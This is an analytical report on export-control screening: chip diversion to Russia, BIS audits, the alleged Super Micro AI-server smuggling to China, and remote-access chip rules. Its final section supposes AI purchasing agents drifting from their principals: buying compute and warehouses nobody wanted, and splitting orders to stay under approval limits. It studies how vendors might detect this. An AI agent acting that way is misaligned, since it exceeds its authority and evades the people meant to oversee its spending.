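BIS, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom then drew up the Common High Priority List, which has 50 categories of goods that Russia wants for its weapons programmes. Each category has a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which customs officers around the world use to classify goods, so researchers can search customs records for companies that have shipped these goods to Russia. The Trade Integrity Project's list, which BIS recommends to exporters, draws on public trade data of this kind.

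This data can expose a trader that no government has listed. But a company appears in it only after shipping something, and only if public records show the shipment under the company's own name. The categories are also broad, and a seller still has to decide whether a trader in the data has a good explanation.

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, collects the best evidence on how well all this worked. It cites estimates by the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. Before the sanctions, Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month. Imports fell to an average of $565 million a month in the first six months of sanctions, but returned to about the old level in the next six. From January to October 2023 they averaged $932 million a month, only 10 percent below the level before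 the sanctions.

The estimates measure value, and Russia was reportedly paying much higher prices, so the quantity of goods may have fallen by more than 10 percent. Even so, the estimates suggest that Russia's buyers had found new routes within about a year.

Some of those routes were visible in the manufacturers' own sales. The inquiry looked at Texas Instruments, Intel, Analog Devices and AMD, four American chipmakers whose products often turn up in Russian weapons. Together they sent over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, and nearly 12 times as many to Armenia, increases that someone watching each country's total should have questioned.

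National totals did not help suppliers detect diversion through Hong Kong and mainland China, which researchers considered the largest remaining sources of Russia's chips. The four companies' exports there fell each year from 2021 to 2023. Those exports were also so much larger than exports to the other countries that a diversion big enough to greatly increase Kazakhstan's figures would not have visibly changed China's.

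### What the chipmakers could have found

The inquiry's most telling evidence dates from early 2024, when BIS gave each of the four companies customs data and asked it to compare the names with its own distribution records. All four found buyers that posed a risk of diversion to Russia and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then ran a further report through commercial risk software and found 11 more.

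A risky buyer isn't necessarily a diverter. But the companies had the sales records all along, and they could have bought similar customs data. The KSE Institute used such data in a June 2023 report. Several banks then contacted the institute to ask how they could use the data, but no chipmaker contacted it.

The Senate staff also looked at how the companies responded when investigators found their chips in weapons. Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons, sends manufacturers "trace requests" with a component's markings and asks who bought it. With the answers, investigators can trace a part from a wrecked drone back to the company that diverted it.

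| Company | Response to trace requests, as of mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| AMD | Replied in three to four months, with manufacturing dates and, where available, the distributor and intended end user |
| Intel | Answered 31 requests, more than two-thirds of them after six months or longer; in one case it referred the group to its public list of distributors |
| Texas Instruments | Received over 100 requests from August 2022 but had sent no findings by July 2024 |
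| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024; it contacted the group that July |

None of the four suppliers audited every distributor's export controls each year. In July 2023 someone sent Texas Instruments the names of diverted products and photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia. The tip concerned a customer of its largest distributor. Texas Instruments and the distributor both investigated and blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments never audited the distributor to find out how the customer had got through its controls.

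Manufacturers can also miss diverted orders when they sell directly rather than through distributors, if they ask buyers for too little information. By 2023 Texas Instruments made about 75 percent of its revenue from direct sales, up from 35 percent in 2019, and it should have known much more about its buyers as a result. But when BIS asked about a suspected diverter who had bought chips on the company's website, the company could show only that the buyer had ticked a box to confirm that the purchase wasn't for military use.

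Analog Devices found more suspicious buyers when it tightened its checks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the company told its distributors to stop selling to brokers, resellers and freight forwarders, and set up a team to search sales data for signs of resale. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 fiscal year. According to *Testimony of Michelle Stout* (2024), the new rules led the company to refuse about 5,000 actual and potential customers, none of which was on the Entity List at the time, though BIS later added some. All of them would therefore have passed a name check against that list.

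Many of the 5,000 were probably honest, as Stout acknowledged. The company has about 125,000 customers, so it turned away the equivalent of 4 percent of them to stop an unknown number of diversions. A large chipmaker can afford the lost sales more easily than a small manufacturer that depends on resellers.

### Counterfeits, old stock and resale

The companies replied that much of the problem was outside their control. Stout said that every diversion Analog Devices knew of appeared to have happened further down the distribution chain, and that stopping diversion completely was "nearly impossible". Texas Instruments said it had sold more than 100 billion chips in 2021 and 2022 alone. Chips can work for 15 years or more, some cost only a few cents, and a buyer can take them out of household appliances.

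Scurry (2024) testified that the AMD chips traced from the battlefield were typically many years old, and that many others were counterfeit or carried false markings.

Old stock and counterfeits limit what screening can catch. No check in 2024 could have stopped a chip that AMD sold lawfully in 2014, and a manufacturer has no sales record for a counterfeit. But old stock can't explain chips made after the invasion, and an investigator from Conflict Armament Research told the Senate in February 2024 that these were a growing share of the American chips in downed Russian weapons. AMD's experience may differ because the AMD chips investigators usually find are reprogrammable ones, which last unusually long.

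More recent finds also point to new supplies. In November 2026, YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported that a Geran-4 drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. If the dates are genuine, the chips reached the battlefield within about eight months of leaving the factory. Markings can be false, but a manufacturer can often check a date against its production records, so its replies to trace requests matter most when it suspects a counterfeit.

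The companies' strongest point is about resale, but it is also a reason to audit distributors. If, as the companies say, their direct customers aren't diverting the chips, they need to know more about their customers' customers. The Senate staff, who worked for the Democratic majority, probably overestimated how much manufacturers could see. But the customs data exercise shows that the companies could have found more than they did.

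### Whether the flow has fallen

Evidence from 2026 shows that Western parts still reach Russian weapons makers, but not how many. Ukraine has counted 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. In February 2024, the Senate heard of an earlier Ukrainian count of 2,797. Investigators have since had more time and more wreckage to examine, so the increase doesn't show that the flow has doubled.

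Russian weapons contain parts from several countries. Ukraine found Japanese-made components in about 90 percent of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks, according to *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026). Most of these components were civilian parts that had passed through third countries. A missile or drone counts towards the figure if it contains even one Japanese-made part, so the figure doesn't show that Japanese companies screen badly.

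Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in October 2026 that export restrictions were having an effect, but not enough, according to BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»*. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Russia's imports fell sharply at first, and the controls seem to have made its purchases slower and more expensive. But nothing suggests that suppliers have since closed the routes that opened in late 2022.

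### How governments check after delivery

Governments can visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there, but a manufacturer usually can't unless it installs or services them. US officials call their visits end-use checks. A check before shipment tests whether the buyer is genuine, and one after shipment tests whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 of them, about 3 percent, took place before shipment, when officials could still have stopped the export. These pre-license checks are part of BIS's review of licence applications. It handled about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, or roughly one pre-license check for every 560 applications. Most ordinary goods don't need a licence, so BIS has no application to check and an official can visit only after the buyer has the goods.

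Few exports get a visit. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined checks in mainland China and Hong Kong. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a check after shipment, or one in every 14,600. Officials choose shipments that look risky, so a suspicious export is more likely to get a visit, but an ordinary-looking one almost certainly won't.

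The auditors also found that BIS had not finished 99 of the 642 checks it had chosen. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99, and those 23 covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had completed the paperwork on time, and half had been open for more than a year. As a result, staff had failed to start preliminary investigations after five checks and had not added the Chinese parties in 13 checks to an internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the BIS computer system couldn't alert them to overdue checks. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

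In May, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) had found related problems with checks for diversion to Russia and Belarus. Officers made 676 such checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023. They rated 544 buyers favourably and 38 unfavourably, and could not verify the other 94. About a fifth of the checks failed to confirm that the goods were where they should be. This overstates the rate for trade in general, because BIS had picked these exports as risky, but it suggests that the visits were worthwhile.

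However, staff chose targets inconsistently. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and one staff member looked back 12 months while another looked back up to five years. Most of the staff the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use BIS's main guidelines for choosing targets.

When an officer can't verify a buyer, BIS staff are supposed to nominate it for the public Unverified List, but the May audit found that they didn't always complete the follow-up. A manufacturer might then search the list, find nothing and sell to a company that an American officer had failed to locate.

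### Which goods suit supplier screening

Supplier screening works best for specialised, expensive goods that few companies make. The president of CSI Technologies recognised Iraq's capacitor order because he knew what the specifications were for. The seller of atomic clocks could reasonably insist on visiting Alex Yue's laboratory before selling him another one. Neither supplier could have checked each order this closely if it had a million orders for a part that costs a few cents.

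| | Specialised equipment | Mass-market components |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Few, so officials can warn most of them | Many, and old stock competes with new |
| What an order reveals | The specification may point to a particular use | The same chip can manage a battery in a toothbrush or a drone |
| Cost of a careful check | Small compared with the sale | Often more than the profit on the order |
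| After delivery | Installation and servicing may show where the item is | The item may sit in a storeroom for years and change hands several times |
| Most useful checks | An engineer's questions before the sale | Limits on resellers, distributor audits and trade data |

Price alone isn't a reliable guide, since Iraq's whole capacitor order cost only $10,490. A maker can also lose track of an expensive machine if it sells through a careless stockist. Company C's experience shows that a specialist can be good at spotting suspicious buyers and still lose track of its own products. Advanced AI chips, which smugglers have also diverted, are expensive and made by few companies, but they often pass through several companies before anyone uses them.

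A company can also vary its checks by product. Texas Instruments, which sells more than 80,000 products, says it now makes extra manual checks on certain parts and customers. AMD could ask buyers much more about its reprogrammable chips, which investigators find most often, than about an ordinary laptop processor. For the cheapest parts, a manufacturer will learn more from looking for unusual patterns across thousands of sales, such as the jump in exports to Kazakhstan, than from questioning each buyer. This can expose a new route within months, but usually only after the first shipments have gone through.

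## Applying the method to AI chips and rented computing

Advanced AI chips suit supplier screening well, because few companies make them and a server full of them can cost as much as a house. But unlike a vacuum pump, a chip can run calculations over the internet for someone in another country. BIS has therefore told sellers how to check the companies that buy AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also regulated whom some of those companies rent them to.

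### Red flags for data-centre buyers

In May 2025 BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven red flags for AI chips and the servers that contain them. Several adapt checks that exporters already used, such as comparing a buyer's address with those of restricted parties. BIS also tells sellers to look for suspicious differences between the English and other-language versions of a buyer's website.

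Another flag, specific to data centres, applies when a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it is ordering. A seller can estimate the power needed from the size of the order. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a customer ordering 1,000 of these servers needs about 10 megawatts, plus more for cooling. A grid connection of that size is much harder to fake than a company website. A further flag applies when a company that rents out computing power can't confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China.

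Two of the flags are so broad that they are little use alone. One covers any customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them. The other covers customers that had received some before then and have since bought many more. Demand for AI chips has grown so much since 2022 that almost any serious buyer fits one description or the other. If one in 2,000 orders is a diversion, and the two flags together catch every diversion but also 95 percent of honest orders, the chance that a flagged order is a diversion is still only about one in 1,900. The flags become useful when the seller combines them with rarer signs, such as a buyer that has no website and can't explain where it will install the servers.

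BIS also recommends seven checks on new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should warn the customer that sending the chips to certain countries requires a licence, and get a signed end-user certificate. The data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers and that the end user is authorised to operate there, and BIS suggests verifying this through a visit or an independent auditor. The seller should also look more closely at sites of 10 megawatts or more, because they could be used to train AI models for Chinese companies on a large scale.

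BIS suggests that chip sellers also ask cloud providers to attest that they won't give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to the chips for training AI models. A seller that follows this advice asks about its customer's customers, as chipmakers should probably have done with the parts that reached Russia. But the attestation comes from the customer being screened, and a similar assurance that CSCC gave Cadence proved worthless.

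### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, had a compliance team, held doubtful shipments and audited its customers. Prosecutors allege that people inside the company evaded these controls. In March 2026 the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

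According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in that company's name. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The front company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, as BIS was publishing its guidance.

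Of the three, only Sun has pleaded guilty. His October 2026 plea covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that a diversion took place, but the allegations about Liaw's role remain unproven. Liaw's trial is due to begin in March 2027.

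The identity of the front company is less certain. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Quartz (2026) notes that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro.

### How the checks failed

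As the front company's purchases grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases to show that the customer had enough data-centre space. If so, the conspirators had prepared false evidence to answer the question about infrastructure that BIS advises sellers to ask.

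They also allegedly prepared fake servers for an audit and a government inspection. Before the audit in August 2025, the group filled a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones. According to KEYT's account of the indictment, one company auditor was off-site at entertainment that the front company had paid for while Sun sent photographs and videos of the fakes. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before Commerce Department officials came to inspect the servers in December 2025.

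An honest auditor could have detected this trick with fairly little effort by switching on some of the servers. If a share d of the servers is fake and the auditor tests n servers at random, the chance of missing every fake is (1 − d)ⁿ. If half are fake, testing five leaves about a 3 percent chance of being fooled. An auditor should also have asked why such expensive and scarce servers were sitting in boxes, since AI servers lose value as newer chips come out and a genuine buyer would want them running in a data centre.

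None of this would help if the auditor were part of the scheme, or if a senior executive could overrule the compliance team. The front company had become one of Super Micro's 15 largest buyers, according to Gerut's *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026). A customer that large deserves more scrutiny, but the sales department also has more reason to protect it. Companies could reduce the danger by letting only compliance staff release a held shipment, and by having them report to independent directors instead of executives with sales targets.

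While the alleged scheme was under way, a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions noted by the company's auditor, Ernst & Young, which had resigned in 2024. The board member found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Eleven transactions are a small sample, and even a careful review could have missed a well-hidden front company. A second investigation, in 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). The company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies but published few details. Both investigations answered to the board, so the trial and the government's continuing inquiries should be better evidence of who knew what.

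### How the investigation began

Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what first drew their attention to Super Micro. The December 2025 inspection came only three months before the charges, so investigators may already have suspected the front company. But BIS also inspects shipments because they look risky on paper, so the inspection alone doesn't show that BIS had received a tip.

The criminal case might have started with a supplier. Nvidia had asked Super Micro to investigate how its chips were reaching China and whether someone was forging server serial numbers, according to an article on the technology site Wccftech that seems to date from late 2024. Nothing published connects that request to the case. Someone on the compliance team could also have contacted BIS after seeing a hold lifted. For now, the origin of the case is unknown, as it is for many others.

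In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). Nvidia has reportedly responded to the investigations by tightening its checks on servers (Chen, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, 2026). Nvidia is in a strong position to do this because a server maker that loses its supply of Nvidia chips has little to sell.

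### Renting chips instead of buying them

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced American chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever its offices are. But that company could still legally rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by someone else. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

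BIS had narrowed this gap slightly in its May 2025 guidance. It warned that a seller could need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if the seller knew that the chips would be used to train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover a cloud provider training an ordinary commercial chatbot for a Chinese customer.

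On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much more of the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it has knowledge, in the broad American sense, that advanced chips will go into an overseas data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. The purpose no longer has to be military. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

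The official text refers to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with those terms in federal documents. The rule covers chips that cloud companies already rent out, and isn't limited to machines smarter than people.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

The licence requirement begins above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The US control list uses this unit to compare chips that calculate with numbers of different lengths. The formula is:

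TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations a second. The formula includes a 2 because each operation combines two steps. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score at both bit lengths.

Nvidia's published speed for the most powerful version of the H100 is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Manufacturers already count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so there is no need to double the figure again:

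1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's later H200 has more memory but about the same processing speed, so it takes the same number of chips to reach the threshold. The newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP, reaches it with about 334 chips. When BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it placed the H200 below 21,000 TPP, which is consistent with this calculation.

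About 95 eight-chip servers hold 760 H100s and need roughly a megawatt of power before cooling. A data centre could therefore be well below the 10-megawatt size that BIS singled out in 2025 and still have several times the computing power set by the new threshold. A seller that closely examines only the largest sites will miss some that could need a licence.

The threshold is low by the standards of AI companies, but a cluster of that size is still useful for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months to train its V3 model. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. At the same efficiency, 760 chips would take about five months.

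### When the use changes later

A data centre's customers can change long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and the exporter has no reason to expect Chinese customers. A year later, the operator wants to rent 800 of the chips to a company in Shenzhen. Those chips provide about 12.6 million TPP, so the operator itself would need a US licence for the change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, it would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

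If the operator rented out only 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, it would stay below the threshold. But it also has to count chips at linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Another 100 chips for the same customer at a linked site in Johor would take the total over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

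US export rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption doesn't cover a foreign product containing the chips when someone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

Some data centres were already renting more than this to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. The operators have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applications took 62 days on average in 2025, so an operator would need to apply by mid-December to expect an answer in time.

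An operator in another country may doubt that BIS could fine it, but it would still depend on American suppliers for its next generation of chips, and the threat of losing access to those chips may matter more to it than any fine.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A data centre operator can apply these methods only if it knows who its customers are. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal was partly a response to concern about foreign hackers renting American servers under false names. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

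The proposal would have covered customers that the November 2026 rule seems to miss. The rule applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so a Chinese company renting chips that have never left Virginia appears to fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS require licences for remote access to chips, including those in the United States. The House passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed either. Like the whistleblower bill, this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

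Explicit authority could also strengthen the legal basis for the existing controls. BIS told companies for years that cloud computing was not an export, and a data centre operator that relied on that advice could use it to challenge a penalty. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier cloud arrangements are open to dispute.

### The dispute over tighter rules

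Chip companies have opposed broad controls before. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told BIS that the rule was written without formal industry consultation, was poorly calibrated, and risked undermining American leadership. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. The new rule is narrower, but companies again had no chance to comment before it took effect. They can comment until 19 January 2027.

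They may also have to persuade people outside BIS. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Supporters of tighter control argue that renting a chip gives a company most of what it would gain by owning one. BIS calls the new rule a logical extension of its limits on selling chips, and that seems right for training. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a manufacturer can't take back a pump it has shipped to Tehran. But once a model is trained, the customer can download it and use it elsewhere, so the provider has to notice the problem before training ends.

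The cost of checking a customer is easier to justify for a large contract than for a small one. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year, so a provider can afford to spend several days investigating the customer. It can't afford to do that for a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, but under the rule it has little reason to investigate small accounts unless many of them turn out to belong to one company. Resellers are harder to deal with because the provider may know only the reseller's name and has to rely on the reseller to check its own customers.

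Cloud companies also have reason to worry about privacy. Without reading a customer's data, a provider can find out who owns the customer, how many chips it rents and for how long. The exception for recommender systems is a bigger problem, because the same chips can train a shopping algorithm or a chatbot. A provider relying on the exception has to trust the customer's description or look more closely at what the customer is running. Academic proposals for customer checks by computing providers have a similar problem.

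The threshold is the part of the rule most likely to change after companies comment, and Morrison Foerster expects both the number and the method of adding up linked sites to be contentious. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which might suggest that each customer has its own allowance. But Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to Chinese companies together, so a cautious operator would count their computing power together.

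TPP also measures only speed, so it ignores how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it and gets about 160 times as much computing. A limit on total calculations over several months would more closely track the risk of someone training a powerful model, but providers would have to keep a running total for each customer and its affiliates.

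A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each provider could host separate copies. Each rental would be below the threshold and might look normal to the provider, but the customer would have 3,500 chips, more than four times the limit. Someone would have to compare the five providers' records to notice the total.

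## Could vendors notice and report an AI-run buyer?

In a typical diversion, somebody on the buyer's side knows where the goods are going and hides it from the seller. An organisation could also start buying things that nobody in charge of it wants if it becomes an AI-run buyer, meaning that AI systems decide what it buys with little or no human direction. Companies already let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, make purchases for them, and a company becomes an AI-run buyer if people stop checking those purchases. The agents might then buy unwanted things because someone gave them a badly worded goal, because an attacker took control of them, or because they are pursuing some aim of their own.

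Suppose the food-packaging firm with one small plant hands all its purchasing to AI agents. For a year they buy film, cardboard and machine parts, and the directors gradually stop reading the reports. The agents then rent AI chips, order servers, lease a warehouse and hire electricians to fit it out. They pay every bill on time, and none of the purchases is illegal, but the directors would stop all of it if they knew. Which of the firm's vendors would see a sign that something was wrong, and whom would that vendor tell?

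Reporting an AI-run buyer can be simpler than reporting a suspicious buyer in export control. An exporter that tells a smuggler about its suspicions helps the smuggler, as the maker of the hybrid couplers did when it wrote to Imran Khan. But a vendor with suspicions about the packaging firm can call one of its directors, which may solve the problem in five minutes. The vendor's ordinary dealings with such a firm can serve as a tripwire that alerts someone able to act, and the government need not be involved. Reporting is harder when the vendor has nobody to call, because the company's only director lent a name for a fee or because the AI agents answer the phone and the post.

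### Why "the buyer is an AI" can't be the warning sign

Too many honest buyers already use AI agents for vendors to treat that alone as suspicious. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). By late October, more than 10 million people had used it, and Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are now available to ordinary subscribers worldwide and switched on by default for large business customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

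Most of these shoppers are not AI-run buyers in the sense used here. When a Dot pays through OpenAI's new digital wallet, the user reviews the items and approves the total with a face or fingerprint scan. That may change, because OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, type of purchase or time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

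Shops disagree about whether to accept agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks websites not to block agents by accident and payment firms to make sure their risk systems recognise agents' legitimate purchases. Steele reports that Amazon has blocked Muse and that United Airlines restricts agents on its own sites and through travel agencies. Shops can have good commercial reasons for this, but as a safety measure, a general ban would mostly encourage honest users to disguise their agents as people, and vendors would then know less about who was buying.

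### What each vendor would see

A cloud provider would see the packaging firm's use of rented computing grow. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that providers already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. For large customers, this is probably enough to tell how much computing they use and whether they are training an AI model or running a finished one. To learn what the model is doing, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. If the firm rented 200 chips around the clock at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would pay about $3.5 million a year. That would be hard to explain for a business with one small plant, but the provider's sales team might see it as ordinary growth.

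The company that supplies the AI model could see much more, because it may process the agents' instructions and their reasons for each purchase. It may also run the computer the agent works on. Each Dot gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, and Muse has a separate virtual machine for each user. A provider that read this material could find agents planning to lease a warehouse that nobody asked for.

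But business customers expect confidentiality, and the provider would be reporting a fault in its own product. The provider may also profit from the purchases. Meta, for example, plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. If the firm ran a free, downloaded model on its own servers, no model provider would see anything.

A hardware seller has an obvious reason to ask why a food packager wants AI servers. It could use the checks that BIS recommends for data centres, such as asking whether the site has enough power and cooling. But the agents could truthfully say that it does, since they have leased a suitable warehouse and hired electricians. If the order goes through a reseller, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

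The maker of a specialised machine is better placed, because its engineers know what the machine is for. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on checking what AI agents buy, gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the payment, all without a person involved. An engineer at the manufacturer might see that the part doesn't fit any machine the customer owns, and call to ask. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to call, because doing so would catch ordinary mistakes as well as something worse, but nobody would call about a cheap part from a web shop.

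A bank sees payments to all the other vendors, so it could notice that a packaging firm now spends most of its money on computing. It knows little about the goods, but it is the only vendor here that might be legally required to report the buyer. Its reporting duty also covers unexplained transactions that are unusual for the customer. But companies do change their business, and buying servers is lawful, so a bank could easily accept a new line of business as a sufficient explanation.

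Contractors may be the only people who visit an AI-run buyer's premises. An electrician in the warehouse could notice that no employee comes by, that every instruction arrives as a message, and that nobody can say what the building is for. However, electricians often work on empty sites for absent clients, so they may not find this suspicious, especially when the client pays promptly. An outside auditor would see the whole pattern in the accounts and already reports to the owners, but audits may happen only once a year, and many small companies don't need one.

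### Which export red flags carry over

Some of BIS's red flags would help vendors notice an AI-run buyer, but the quickest checks, on names and destinations, are the least useful.

| Export red flag | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The item doesn't fit the business | Yes | A food packager has as little use for AI servers as a bakery has for sophisticated lasers |
| Unexplained end use | Partly | No person may know what the purchase is for, but an AI agent can write a plausible reason for almost anything |
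| Odd payment | Partly | Cash is unlikely, but a run of orders just below a spending limit would be suspicious |
| Refusing installation or training | Perhaps in reverse | Agents can't lift or wire anything, so they may need more help than other customers |
| Little or no business background | Mostly not | The company may be old and respectable |
| Destination and route | Mostly not | The goods may be going to an ordinary address in the same country |
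| Restricted-party lists | No | No government lists companies whose purchasing has drifted |

The end-use flags need the most rethinking, because reluctance and evasive answers suggest a nervous or badly prepared human buyer. An AI agent can give prompt, polite and detailed answers whether or not they are true. The seller learns more by asking for evidence, such as the contract the new servers are needed for, and by asking to speak to a person.

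Payment red flags also apply to AI-run buyers, but in a different form. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), bank customers used to split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Companies are likely to set similar thresholds for their agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent handles routine invoices within a set range, but a person must approve any new, higher-value vendor and confirm the approval with a biometric check. An agent might split its orders to avoid needing approval. The vendor usually won't know the limit, but it can notice a pattern such as twelve orders of $9,900 from one customer.

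Being unable to reach a responsible person is a warning sign with no close equivalent on BIS's list. To check, the vendor would ask to speak to a director or employee who can confirm the order, using a phone number from a company register rather than one supplied by the agent. Researchers already test whether AI systems can pass identity checks, so a scanned passport or a video call may not be enough for a large order. For a multimillion-dollar contract, a vendor can afford to send someone to meet the customer.

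### Five accounts in 300,000

Suppose a large cloud provider has 300,000 accounts run by AI agents, five of which have drifted. These figures are invented, as are the accuracies in the table. The provider first looks for purchases that don't fit the customer's business. This flags four of the five drifted accounts and 2 percent of the honest ones. It then tries to reach a responsible person at every flagged account, and fails at three of the four drifted accounts and 0.5 percent of the honest ones.

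| Test | Drifted accounts | Honest accounts | Share that have drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is an AI agent | 5 | 299,995 | 1 in 60,000 |
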